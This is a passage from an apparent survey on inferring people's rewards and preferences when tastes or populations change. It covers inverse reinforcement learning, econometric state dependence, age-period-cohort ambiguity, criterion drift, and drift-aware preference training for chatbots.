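Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi tested the method on 100 simulated people with a true altruism of 0.1 and a labour cost of 1. The error in the labour cost was about 0.0000000002, and the estimate of altruism grew more accurate as they simulated more rounds. The labour cost result is less impressive than it looks because the simulated people, unlike real people, followed the linear rule without any mistakes. Two of them with different states would be enough to find the slope and intercept exactly.

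This result is compatible with the finding of Lambrecht and Laurière that costs in linear-quadratic games are not unique, because here the regulator's known charges fix the scale of the costs and the record follows individual people instead of only the mean and covariance. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi say that the unknowns are probably identifiable because of the structure they assumed. They leave records of the whole population, and populations whose members differ, to future work.

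### What maximum entropy selects

When many rewards fit, some methods choose a policy instead of choosing a reward directly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) considers a population whose distribution stays constant. The analyst lists *features* of behaviour that might matter to people, such as tolls paid or time spent waiting, and measures their long-run averages. Many policies would keep this distribution unchanged and match these averages. The method selects the one with the highest *causal entropy*, which is the most random of them given what people know when they act. This selection also yields the reward, expressed as weights on the features.

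The result depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose three ferries that never get crowded charge 0, 1 and 2, and 45%, 10% and 45% of passengers take them, so the average fare is 1. If the fare is the only feature, the method selects the most random policy with an average fare of 1, which sends a third of the passengers to each ferry. It gives the fare a weight of zero and misses that people avoid the middle ferry. With a separate feature for each ferry, the method reproduces the observed shares and infers that the middle ferry is worth 1.50 less than the others.

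*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allows the reward to be almost any smooth function instead of a weighted sum of a few chosen features. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on their situation, the policy recovered with this method had less than a tenth of the error of one recovered with a linear reward that had about as many parameters. Alkır and colleagues also report that their recovered policies closely match the true ones in a model of malware and a model of consumer choice.

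Both tests measure how well the method reproduces behaviour in the crowd that the analyst observed. A good match there is weak evidence of how people would respond to a different crowd. In the bridge example, an analyst might use two features: whether a commuter takes the bridge, and the traffic she meets if she does. With 60% on the bridge, the second feature is always 0.6 times the first, so the data can't determine each weight separately. A program that starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps towards a better fit will stop at a = 0.298 and c = −0.179. These values reproduce the 60% exactly. They also imply that drivers slightly enjoy traffic, and they predict that a toll of 1 would reduce the share on the bridge to 34.5%, lower than the prediction from any of the three pairs in the table.

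## Telling changed rewards from a changed population

When people's choices shift from one year to the next, their rewards may have changed, or different people may be choosing. Suppose a city has two types of commuter. Type A drives on 90% of mornings and type B on 20%, and both take the train on the rest. In the first year, 75% of commuters are type A, so the overall driving rate is 72.5%. Then many type A commuters move away and type B commuters replace them. Type A's share falls to 25%, and the overall driving rate falls to 37.5%.

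An analyst who fits one softmax reward to everyone, with a temperature of 1, infers that driving was better than the train by log(72.5/27.5) = 0.97 in the first year and worse by 0.51 in the second. Nobody's reward has changed, but the fitted rewards make it look as if tastes changed a lot. Like other pooled rewards, the fitted reward also predicts poorly. If the city now makes driving worse by 1 for everybody, driving will fall to 26%, while the fitted reward implies 18%.

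The analyst can at least rule out a change in temperature. In a one-off softmax choice between two options, the better option gets more than half the choices at any temperature. For example, if driving is better by 0.97, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 lowers its share from 72.5% to 52.4%.

This argument works for a single type, but not for every mixed population. Suppose 60% of people prefer driving by 0.5 and 40% prefer the train by 2. The population as a whole drives on 42% of mornings at a temperature of 1 and on 60% at a temperature of 0.1, because at a low temperature people nearly always follow even a weak preference. In the city with types A and B, the larger group in the first year also has the stronger preference, so a temperature change shared by both types could not have taken the total below half.

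### Following the same people

The city's totals would have been the same if nobody had moved and 50 of every 75 type A commuters had started to behave like type B. Recording several choices per person, from a new sample each year, would reveal the mix of types in each year, but not whether type B commuters had replaced type A commuters or type A commuters had changed their behavior.

A record that follows the same people would distinguish changed rewards from a changed population. If only the population's composition changed, everyone who appears in both years drives as often as before. If rewards drifted, half of the people in the record go from driving on 90% of mornings to 20%.

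Dropout can distort this comparison. Suppose the record comes from a navigation app with 100 users, 75 of type A and 25 of type B. If nobody's tastes change but 67 of the type A users delete the app, driving among the remaining users falls to 37%. The analyst can correct for this by comparing each remaining user's choices with her own earlier ones.

That correction fails when people leave *because* their rewards have changed. Suppose 50 of the type A users lose their taste for driving, and 40 of those delete the app because they no longer need it. Among the 60 users with complete records, driving falls from 61% to 49%. Among all 100, it falls by 35 percentage points, so the complete records show about a third of the change. If new type B users then join, the analyst may attribute the rest of the decline to the changed mix of users.

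When no record follows individuals, the analyst can compare similar people across years. If the city's surveys record who has a parking space at home, and people with a space drive as often in both years, a changed population is the more likely explanation for the overall change in driving. But the mix of types may also have shifted among people with a parking space, and the surveys would not show that.

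### A toll that may change tastes

A change in circumstances causes the same difficulty even if the population doesn't change. In the bridge and tunnel example, 60% of commuters used the bridge, which showed only that a = 0.405 + 0.6c, where a is the appeal of the empty bridge and c is the dislike of traffic. A toll of 1 was supposed to provide the second equation needed to solve for a and c.

Suppose the city introduces the toll and the share on the bridge falls to 48.9%. If tastes have stayed the same, c must be 5. But c could also be 0 if a rose from 0.405 to 0.956 when the toll began, perhaps because the city spent the revenue on a smoother road. Any value of c fits if a changes by about 0.55 − 0.11c, so c = 1 would require a rise of 0.44.

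If tastes may have changed, the toll adds an unknown, the new value of a, along with its extra equation, so the observer knows no more about c than before. So a change can identify rewards only if it is known not to affect them.

Partial knowledge about the change in a narrows the possible values of c. If the observer has reason to believe that a changed by no more than 0.1 in either direction, c must be between about 4.1 and 5.9.

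Removing the toll might distinguish the two explanations. The share returns to 60% if c is 5, but rises to 72% if c is 0 and the road is still smooth. But suppose a increased because people who pay for the bridge feel entitled to enjoy it, and they stop feeling this way once the toll is removed. The share then returns to 60% under both explanations.

The reason for the toll matters too. If the council chose its date because a contractor finished the booths that week, a simultaneous change in taste would be a coincidence. But if it acted because residents had turned against cars, tastes were already changing, and comparing choices before and after the toll can't separate its effect from the effect of changing tastes. A similar city without a toll can serve as a check, provided that tastes would have changed in the same way in both cities.

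For some purposes the city doesn't need to separate a from c. Rawat and Rust note that when a policy has varied enough in the past, analysts can make some predictions directly from how people responded. If the toll has often gone up and down for reasons unrelated to taste, the city can use the record to predict how people would respond to another toll in the same range. But Rawat and Rust say the analyst needs to know people's preferences to work out how much better or worse off the toll makes them.

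### Habit or lasting difference

In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), the economist James Heckman distinguished two explanations for why people who have done something before are more likely to do it again. Doing it may have changed their preferences, prices or constraints, which he called *true state dependence*. Or they may always have been more inclined to do it, so their past behavior only reflects a lasting difference between people, which he called *spurious state dependence*.

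The answer matters for unemployment policy. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that relieving unemployment for a short time lowers it in the long run, because people who keep working gain experience that helps them stay in work. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that people simply differ in how prone they are to unemployment, in which case short-term relief has no lasting effect.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each year a woman draws a ball from her urn and works if it is red.

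| The urns | Does past work predict future work? |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn, and it never changes | No |
| Each woman has a different urn, and it never changes | Yes, because it reveals which urn she has |
| All start the same, and each red draw adds red balls | Yes, because working makes later work more likely |
| All start the same, and random swaps change the contents whatever she draws | Yes, but less so the longer ago it was |

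The order of events helps tell these apart. If each woman's urn is different but fixed, a woman who works in one year out of three is equally likely to do so in the first, the middle or the last. Heckman's data include 332 women aged 30 to 44, followed from 1968 to 1970. Of those who worked in exactly one year, 12 worked in the first, 4 in the middle and 16 in the last. Working years therefore cluster more than fixed urns would imply. But habit, random swaps and a change in circumstances, such as the birth of a child, would all cause clustering.

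Some habits cannot be detected from records of choices, however long the records are. Suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball. Each year she draws a ball, works if it is red, and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of working two years in a row is then 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It is also 1/3 in a population without habits whose fixed chances of working are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probabilities match for every longer sequence too. In Heckman's version, only red draws add balls, so the habit can be detected. Working and then stopping has a probability of 1/6, and the reverse order has a probability of 1/4, whereas fixed chances would make the two orders equally likely. To detect the symmetrical habit, the observer would need an outside change, such as a lottery for jobs. The winners would keep working more than the losers only if work is habit-forming.

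Heckman estimated a model that allowed for both habit and unmeasured differences between women that persist or fade. For 198 women aged 45 to 59, he measured how much each recent year of work raised the inclination to work, in standard deviations of the unmeasured influences. The estimate was 1.46 when he ignored lasting differences and 0.136 when he allowed for them. In his preferred version, where the unmeasured differences fade steadily, it was nearly twice that, but still less than a fifth of the first estimate. The evidence for habit among these women is modest, since he could reject a zero effect only at the 10% level in the most general model. He found no clear effect for the younger women.

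He also tested the models on the next three years. Of the 198 women, 172 worked either in all three years or in none. A model with neither habit nor lasting differences predicted that about 73 would. Adding habit alone made the overall fit worse, so past behaviour was a poor substitute for properly modelling how people differ.

These estimates assume that unmeasured influences affect a woman's choices but her choices don't affect them. Heckman says he did not test this assumption. If women pick up unrecorded skills at work, the model may treat an effect of working as a lasting difference between people. His sample also included only women who stayed married to the same husband for seven years. This excluded women whose marriages ended, and their reasons for working may have changed when that happened.

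Even a true habit can form without a change in what someone wants. In a first attempt to separate the causes, Heckman attributed 49% of the effect of past work to higher wages, which are part of a woman's circumstances. That figure assumes that local unemployment affects her decision only through wages, an assumption he concedes is easy to challenge. The rest of the effect could include a greater liking for work. Whether this counts as reward drift depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state includes her work history, she has one fixed reward function and has moved to a state where work is worth more to her. The same behaviour looks like drift if the state omits that history.

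### Age, period and cohort

Populations also change because older people die and younger people replace them. The demographer Norman Ryder pointed out in 1965 that a society can change enormously in this way even if no individual does. Sociologists therefore try to separate the effects of *age*, *period* (the calendar year) and *cohort* (the year of birth). Cohort effects change the composition of the population, while age and period effects change individuals or their circumstances.

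Age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Suppose surveys over several decades show three things about commuters' preference for driving over the train. In any given year, it is 0.5 stronger among people ten years older. It doesn't change as the same people age. And 40-year-olds prefer driving by 0.5 less than 40-year-olds did a decade earlier. Two very different accounts fit all of this:

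| Effect on the preference for driving | Replacement | Ageing against the times |
|---|---|---|
| Growing ten years older | 0 | +0.5 |
| Ten calendar years passing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Being born ten years later | −0.5 | 0 |

In the replacement account, no one's taste for driving changes, but each new generation likes driving less. In the other account, people like driving more as they age, but a trend that affects everyone cancels this out.

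*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) gives the general form of the ambiguity. Adding any number to both the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope doesn't change the model's predictions for anyone. The accounts in the table differ by a shift of this kind, with 0.5 as the number.

Fosse and Winship stress that following individuals doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it gives only the sum of the age and period slopes. The sum shows whether people's preferences changed on balance, and in this example it is zero. But it doesn't show what would happen if one of the influences stopped. If the trend against driving comes from a publicity campaign that ends tomorrow, the replacement account is wrong about the cause, and people will start to like driving more as they age. The two accounts give the same forecasts only when all the trends are assumed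 to continue.

Only the linear parts of the three effects are ambiguous. If people of every age suddenly drive less in one year, or if driving drops sharply at retirement in every cohort, the bend is visible in the data. Vocabulary probably also bends with age, since it may grow while people are young and shrink in old age. An analyst can measure that curvature, but not the underlying linear trend.

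Fosse and Winship criticise methods that produce a single answer by imposing a technical constraint, often with little theory behind it. They recommend stating a defensible limit and reporting the range it implies. Suppose we have good reason to think that growing ten years older strengthens the preference for driving by between 0 and 0.2. The cohort effect must then be between −0.5 and −0.3, so generational replacement explains at least 60% of the decline among 40-year-olds. Measuring the causes directly can narrow the range further. For example, scholars who study vocabulary point to the spread of higher education from one cohort to the next, which surveys can record.

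### How much tastes must have changed

Economists can test for stable preferences without assuming a softmax rule. If a shopper buys bundle X when she could have afforded bundle Y, her choice shows that she likes X at least as much as Y. If she later buys Y when X would have cost her less, no single set of preferences explains both choices.

Suppose a smoker has €12 to spend when cigarettes cost €2 a packet and other goods cost €1 each. She buys 4 packets and 4 other goods. Cigarettes then fall to €1 a packet, and she spends €9 on 2 packets and 7 other goods. She could have bought the second bundle for €11 at the old prices, and the first for €8 at the new prices. If she chose what she liked best each time, her tastes must have changed.

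*Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) measures the smallest change in taste that would remove such a contradiction. In its model, a person's utility is a fixed function of everything she buys plus a changing amount per unit of one good, here tobacco. A loss of taste for tobacco then acts like a tax on it. This smoker's contradiction disappears if she behaves as though a packet cost more than €1.50 in the second period, so her willingness to pay for a packet must have fallen by more than €0.50. In the paper's terms, this fall is the *taste wedge*, and the *virtual price* is the price that would produce the same behaviour without a change in taste.

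If the amount of tobacco bought is different in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone can provably explain any finite record of prices and purchases, so no such record can refute the model, however erratic the other purchases are. The model is still useful for finding the smallest change in taste that would explain the record, but this is only a lower bound on the actual change. If cigarettes doubled in price and a smoker halved her consumption, the price rise alone might explain the drop, which would make the smallest change zero, but she could also have lost some of her taste for them.

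Adams and colleagues applied this to British spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000. They took people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, split them by whether they had stayed at school beyond the legal minimum, and looked at light, moderate and heavy smokers in each group. After adjusting for changes in total spending, they estimated that moderate smokers cut tobacco from 8.3% to 6.7% of their budget if they had less education, and from 3.6% to 0.6% if they had more.

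Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods, but prices alone could not explain the data in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the tastes of the more educated had moved further away from tobacco, a statistically significant difference that did not appear among heavy smokers. When the researchers also took drinking into account, the difference between education groups remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Heavy smokers who also drank heavily hardly changed their tastes.

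The wedges partly reflect lasting differences between groups. Adams and colleagues use one utility function for all six groups and measure every wedge against the tastes of less educated heavy smokers in 1980. A light smoker's wedge would therefore be large even if her tastes had never changed, so its growth over time is better evidence that her tastes changed than its size is.

The surveys also sampled different households each time, so composition is again a problem. The researchers had to assume that the population of smokers was stable, and they chose people over 25 partly because fewer than 5% of smokers start after that age. They also assumed that people kept their rank, so that someone at the 75th percentile of smoking in her group in 1980 was still there in 2000. If heavy smokers quit and light smokers took their place, the surveys could show the same distribution in both years even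 though many individuals' tastes had changed.

What Adams and colleagues call taste may also include beliefs. By 1996, 83% of the more educated and 72% of the less educated said that smoking causes heart disease, and both figures had risen a great deal since 1984. A smoker who learns this may value her health as much as before but smoke less because she now expects smoking to do more harm. The distinction matters to an analyst who wants to know her rewards, though it may not matter to a government choosing between a tax and an information campaign.

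### Drift that looks like a reaction

Tastes that drift at random can look as if they are responding to events. Psychologists study this in experiments where a person or animal repeatedly judges whether a signal is on the left or the right. The *decision criterion* is how strong the evidence has to be before the subject answers "right". Shifting it has the same effect as adding a constant to the subject's reward for one of the answers.

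Suppose a woman leans to the right for a long stretch and then to the left for an equally long one. While she leans right, she answers correctly 95% of the time when the signal is on the right, but only 50% of the time when it is on the left. While she leans left, the figures are reversed. She pays no attention to her earlier answers or their results. Yet over the whole record, she repeats her previous answer 57% of the time if it was correct and 68% of the time if it was wrong. Most of her mistakes are in the direction she currently leans, so a mistake is good evidence of her lean, and because the lean persists, she is likely to give the same answer again.

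An analyst might conclude that she sticks to her mistakes, and would also underestimate her sensitivity to the evidence. Moving the signal from left to right raises her log odds of answering "right" by 2.94 within each stretch, but by only 1.94 over the whole record. In a model of rewards, this would make her temperature appear about 1.5 times its true value.

*A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors in simulations. The simulated people ignored their previous answers, but appeared to repeat them more as the drift grew stronger.

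In 2020 Lak and colleagues proposed a correction. A result can't influence an answer that came before it, so any association between today's trial and yesterday's answer must come from drift. The analyst measures this backward association and subtracts it from the forward one. For the woman with the shifting lean, the two are equal, so the corrected estimate is zero, which is right because she doesn't react to results.

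*Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (Gupta and Brody, 2022) shows that the correction fails when people really do react to outcomes. Suppose a man's lean never drifts. He repeats an answer 70% of the time after a success and picks at random after a failure, and he succeeds on 80% of trials whichever answer he gives. Overall, 66% of his answers match the one before, and the rate is the same for answers that turn out to be wrong. The correction subtracts this backward figure from the 50% rate at which he repeats himself after a failure, which gives −16 percentage points. The analyst would wrongly conclude that failure makes him switch.

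In Gupta and Brody's simulations, the correction worked when simulated subjects didn't react to results, or when they stayed after a success and switched after a failure to the same degree. It made other patterns look more like ones in which success and failure have opposite effects. They also applied it to 19 rats with about 50,000 trials each. The rats' uncorrected records varied considerably, but after the correction all of them appeared to stay after a success and switch after a failure. The International Brain Laboratory had reported the same pattern in its own animals after using the correction, although its raw data had shown the animals repeating their answers after failures too. Gupta and Brody's results cast doubt on that finding but don't show what the animals were actually doing.

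Their alternative is to estimate the drift and the reactions together. In simulations, this recovered the true reactions from as few as 1,000 trials, as long as the random steps in the drift were smaller than the noise in perception. With larger steps, the estimated reactions still had the right direction, but their size became biased and variable. For the 19 rats, the estimates preserved the differences between individuals and showed a stronger tendency to switch after failures than the raw data did.

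Those simulations used the drift that the method assumes, in which the lean changes a little at each trial and almost never returns quickly to its average. Vloeberghs and colleagues object that Gupta and Brody fixed the drift's persistence in advance instead of estimating it, and that a wrong value biases the results. If a lean can change abruptly from one trial to the next, an analyst who assumes slow drift may mistake the change for a reaction to what happened just before it.

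## Tracking rewards that change during observation

An observer who is sure that people's tastes are changing, and not just the mix of people, may want to estimate those tastes at each moment. This is harder than inferring a fixed reward function because each new period adds unknowns.

### One free value per state in every period

If a softmax chooser's rewards are fixed, her behaviour in one setting leaves one number free for each state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can differ in every period up to a known end. With a temperature of 1, the rewards that fit her behaviour are

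r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′), summing over next states s′.

The observer can choose a different value function v_t for each period, except that the value after the last period is fixed at zero. With 25 states, five actions and 50 periods, there are 6,250 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only 5,000 independent numbers. That leaves 1,250 free values, one for each state in each period. If the rewards stayed the same throughout, there would be only 125 of them, and the same data would usually determine them up to a constant.

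Steady behaviour therefore does not prove that rewards are steady. Suppose that every day the person with two states switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.7. The level rewards explain this without any change in taste. But her behaviour would be the same if every action that takes her to state 1 were worth 9 less on Monday and both actions in state 1 were worth 10 more on Tuesday. With a discount factor of 0.9, Tuesday's gain of 10 is worth 9 to her on Monday, so the two changes cancel.

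This example assumes that she knows on Monday how her tastes will differ on Tuesday. People can often foresee hunger or tiredness, but not a new taste in music. If she instead expects each day's tastes to last, the theorem for fixed rewards applies separately each day, which still leaves one free number per state per day.

### Assuming that tastes change rarely

To narrow the possibilities, Shehab and colleagues first look for rewards that explain the behaviour while changing as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, then repeats this on the remaining record. Checking whether one reward function can explain a stretch only requires solving linear equations.

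Suppose the person with two states makes her last choice on Friday, when she switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.7. If the probabilities on Thursday were 0.87 and 0.79, both log odds were about 0.5 higher than on Friday. A single reward function can explain this, because on Thursday she still had a reason to care which state she would be in on Friday. If the probabilities on Thursday were 0.6 and 0.7, only the log odds of switching out of state 0 differed from Friday's, so the algorithm would place a change of taste between the two days.

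Shehab and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a solution with the fewest possible changes. The last change can't come earlier than the algorithm puts it, because the final stretch would then be too long for one reward function, and the same reasoning applies to each change before it. The proof relies on the possible length of a stretch being independent of the rewards that follow. The published argument for this alters only the last reward in the stretch, so the rewards would no longer be constant. Adding the same shaping term to every reward in the stretch fixes the argument.

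The result is the minimum number of changes, like the smallest change in taste that would explain a smoker's purchases. The true number could be higher, and each change could have happened later than the algorithm estimates.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, with rewards that changed at five random times. The last column of the table shows how well the inferred stretches of constant rewards match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average score from guessing.

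| Number of runs observed | Changes found, on average | Match with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The method needs so much data because it allows a margin for sampling error, so that it doesn't mistake noise for a change. With 200,000 runs, each square has an average of 8,000 choices at each step. If the agent takes an action 20% of the time, the margin on the logarithm of that probability is about 0.14, which is too large to detect small changes in taste. With 8,000,000 runs, the margin falls to about 0.02.

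All the runs also followed the same schedule of changes. Applying the algorithm to people would require millions of individuals whose tastes changed in the same way at the same moments. The algorithm is therefore more useful for showing what exact data could reveal than for analysing one person's life.

### Assuming a few shared goals

Tastes may also change gradually. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow proposed *dynamic inverse reinforcement learning* for studying animals, whose goals can shift as they become tired, full or curious. As *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes it, the method represents the reward function as a weighted sum of a few *goal maps*, each of which assigns a reward to every location. The maps stay fixed while the weights change smoothly. For example, an animal might have one map that rewards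 being at home and another that rewards being near water, and the weight on the water map would grow as the animal gets thirsty.

The method predicted animal behaviour better than earlier ones, but it assumes that rewards change smoothly. If an animal abruptly stops wanting water, a smooth model spreads the change over several steps. A model that allows only a few changes has the opposite problem and represents a gradual loss of thirst as a few sudden drops. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* compares dynamic IRL with an alternative in which the animal switches between separate reward functions.

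Shehab and colleagues keep the shared maps but don't assume that the weights change smoothly. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column per period. If every column is a mixture of the same two maps, the table has rank at most 2, so they look for rewards that fit the behaviour and give the table the lowest possible rank. Because this is hard to compute, they instead minimise the sum of the table's singular values, which is a standard substitute that usually gives a low rank, but not always the lowest.

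The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent whose desires for home and water drifted at random. The method recovered both maps accurately, while dynamic IRL gave noisier versions. The comparison was uneven because dynamic IRL could handle far fewer demonstrations. Also, the maps "home" and "water" fit the data no better than "home plus water" and "home minus water", so the researchers had to align the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them. An observer of real people could not do this, because the true maps would be unknown.

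Shehab and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with added walls and one with squares that were hard to leave. They scored the predictions by average log-likelihood, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of the prediction | Added walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Lowest-rank rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
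| Old policy, carried over unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Single fixed reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank method came close to the best possible score in both grids. With added walls, the other two inferred rewards did worse than reusing the old policy. But the agent did have two fixed maps, as the method assumes, and the researchers don't prove that the lowest-rank rewards are the true ones.

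### How much of the past to use

These methods reconstruct a whole history of rewards. An observer who only needs to know what people want now can use a *sliding window*, which discards all data older than some limit. A short window contains too few choices, and a long one includes tastes that people no longer have.

Suppose the advantage of driving over the train rises by 0.01 each period, and the observer records 100 choices per period, split almost evenly. With a temperature of 1, the standard error of an advantage estimated from N such choices is 2/√N. A window of 10 periods has 1,000 choices, so the standard error is 0.063. The choices are on average 4.5 periods old, so the estimate is also too low by 0.045. The total error in the table is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

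| Window, in periods | Bias from old data | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.195 | 0.032 | 0.198 |

The best window is about 10 periods. A window of 40 has half the standard error of a window of 10, but is no better overall than using only the latest period. In general, if the drift per period is d and there are m near-even choices per period, the best length is roughly the cube root of 8/(md²). If the advantage drifted an eighth as fast, the best window would be about four times as long. The observer usually doesn't know d, but can choose a window by comparing how well different lengths predict the next period's choices.

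*Exponential down-weighting* reduces the influence of old data gradually. If each period counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the bias is 0.040 and the standard error 0.067, which gives the same total error of 0.078. The methods differ more after a sudden change. Ten periods later, a 10-period window contains no data from before the change, while with exponential weights that data still has 11% of the influence.

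*Constant-step tracking* gives the same result without storing old data. Each period, the observer moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the value estimated from the latest choices. With a step of 0.2, an estimate of 0.50 moves to 0.52 if the latest choices give 0.60. This weights each period 0.8 times as much as the next. If the step shrank over time, as it does in an ordinary average, the estimate would gradually stop responding to new tastes.

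An observer who has reason to believe the drift is steady can do better by fitting a straight line. Fitted over 40 periods, the line removes the bias and gives a standard error of 0.062 for the current value. But if the drift has recently stopped or reversed, the line will overshoot.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies adaptive methods for estimating a utility function that changes over time, with radar as the main application. The observer has noisy measurements of how the radar's reward would change if its settings changed slightly, but records of human choices don't contain such measurements.

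Windows and their alternatives reduce the lag in the estimate, but they don't make the reward function identifiable. Even with no lag, the level and tilted rewards would fit equally well.

### Drift in preference data for AI systems

Potential shaping is not a problem when people compare two chatbot answers, because each comparison is a one-off choice. But developers may collect comparisons over a long time, and older ones may no longer reflect what people want.

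*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) add exponential down-weighting of older comparisons to DPO in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. With a discount of 0.95 per time step, a comparison counts 36% as much as one made 20 steps later. They assume a known limit on how much preferences drift in total, and divide the error into a learning part and a tracking part, much like the standard error and bias above. Their upper bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

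They tested the method on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, using three kinds of simulated drift over 100 time steps:

- *Opinions on global issues.* Answers moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- *A sudden change of judge.* One automatic scoring model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the two disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, it did about as well as ordinary DPO.
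- *From helpfulness to safety.* The labels shifted gradually from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones, and the new method was more than 10 points better.

Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the drift itself made little difference. These experiments show that down-weighting works when preferences drift as the researchers programmed them to, but not whether real preferences drift or how fast. The first experiment also replaced one country's opinions with another's, which is a composition change. Down-weighting treats this the same as preference drift, since it is designed only to match the most recent answers.

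A person's tastes may also change in only some respects. Someone who used to want short answers may now want detailed ones but still want them to be accurate. A sliding window discards what the system had learned about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. The system chooses one of four answers and receives the user's rating of only that answer, so it sometimes has to try answers whose ratings are uncertain.

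PEARL tracks its uncertainty about each combination of user and answer features. In earlier methods of this kind, uncertainty could only fall as data accumulated. In PEARL, it rises again when a prediction is worse than usual for that user, but only for features similar to those of the mispredicted answer. PEARL also experiments more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. It responds quickly because the latest error has a 70% weight in the user's running average. If a user's average error was 0.1 and the next error is 0.5, the average rises to 0.38.

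Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they reversed some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best answer would give 0.875.

| Method | 25% of users inverted | 50% inverted | 75% inverted |
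|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Choosing the answer with the best predicted rating | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| A model that never updates | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of users had their preferences inverted, the model that never updates did worse than random choice. Selective forgetting helped noticeably when at least half the users changed. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and choosing the best prediction scored 0.684.

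This experiment produced partial drift by inverting all of some users' preferences and leaving the other users unchanged, so it doesn't test the case that motivates the method, a person who changes one preference and keeps the rest. The comparison with sliding windows is also weak, because the best window, which scored 0.560 with half the users inverted, held only 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user.

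### People who are still learning

Behaviour can also change because people are learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A tracking method would infer a growing taste for thrillers, although her reward function may not have changed.

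An observer who knows how a person learns can use her progress as evidence of her rewards. Alexis Jacq and colleagues proposed this approach in 2019. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees a series of policies and looks for a reward function that explains each step from one to the next.

Suppose a new commuter drives on 50% of mornings in her first month and 52.5% in her second. An analyst who assumed softmax choice with a temperature of 1 would infer from the second month that driving is only 0.1 better than the train. But suppose she is a *gradient learner*, who adjusts her policy in the direction that raises her average reward fastest. Each month, the log odds of driving then rise by

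learning rate × p(1 − p) × advantage of driving,

where p is her current probability of driving. Her log odds rose by 0.1 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the advantage of driving must be 2. This method can even measure the preferences of someone who will eventually drive every day, when her choices would no longer show how much she prefers it.

The result depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.4, the same improvement would imply an advantage of only 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the rate and that it is small. Small steps are also hard to measure. If the observer estimated each month's policy from 1,000 choices by similar commuters, the inferred advantage of 2 would have a standard error of about 1.8. The 2020 paper avoids this difficulty by letting the observer see the learner's exact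 policy parameters, which can be read from a computer program but not from a person.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn without knowing the person's learning rule. If the person has no regret in the long run, the observer can find her best action by predicting that she prefers whatever she did last. When she repeatedly faces the same one-step choice, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 more than her own regret. But the observer can't learn how much better her best action is than the others, just as when observing an exact optimiser.

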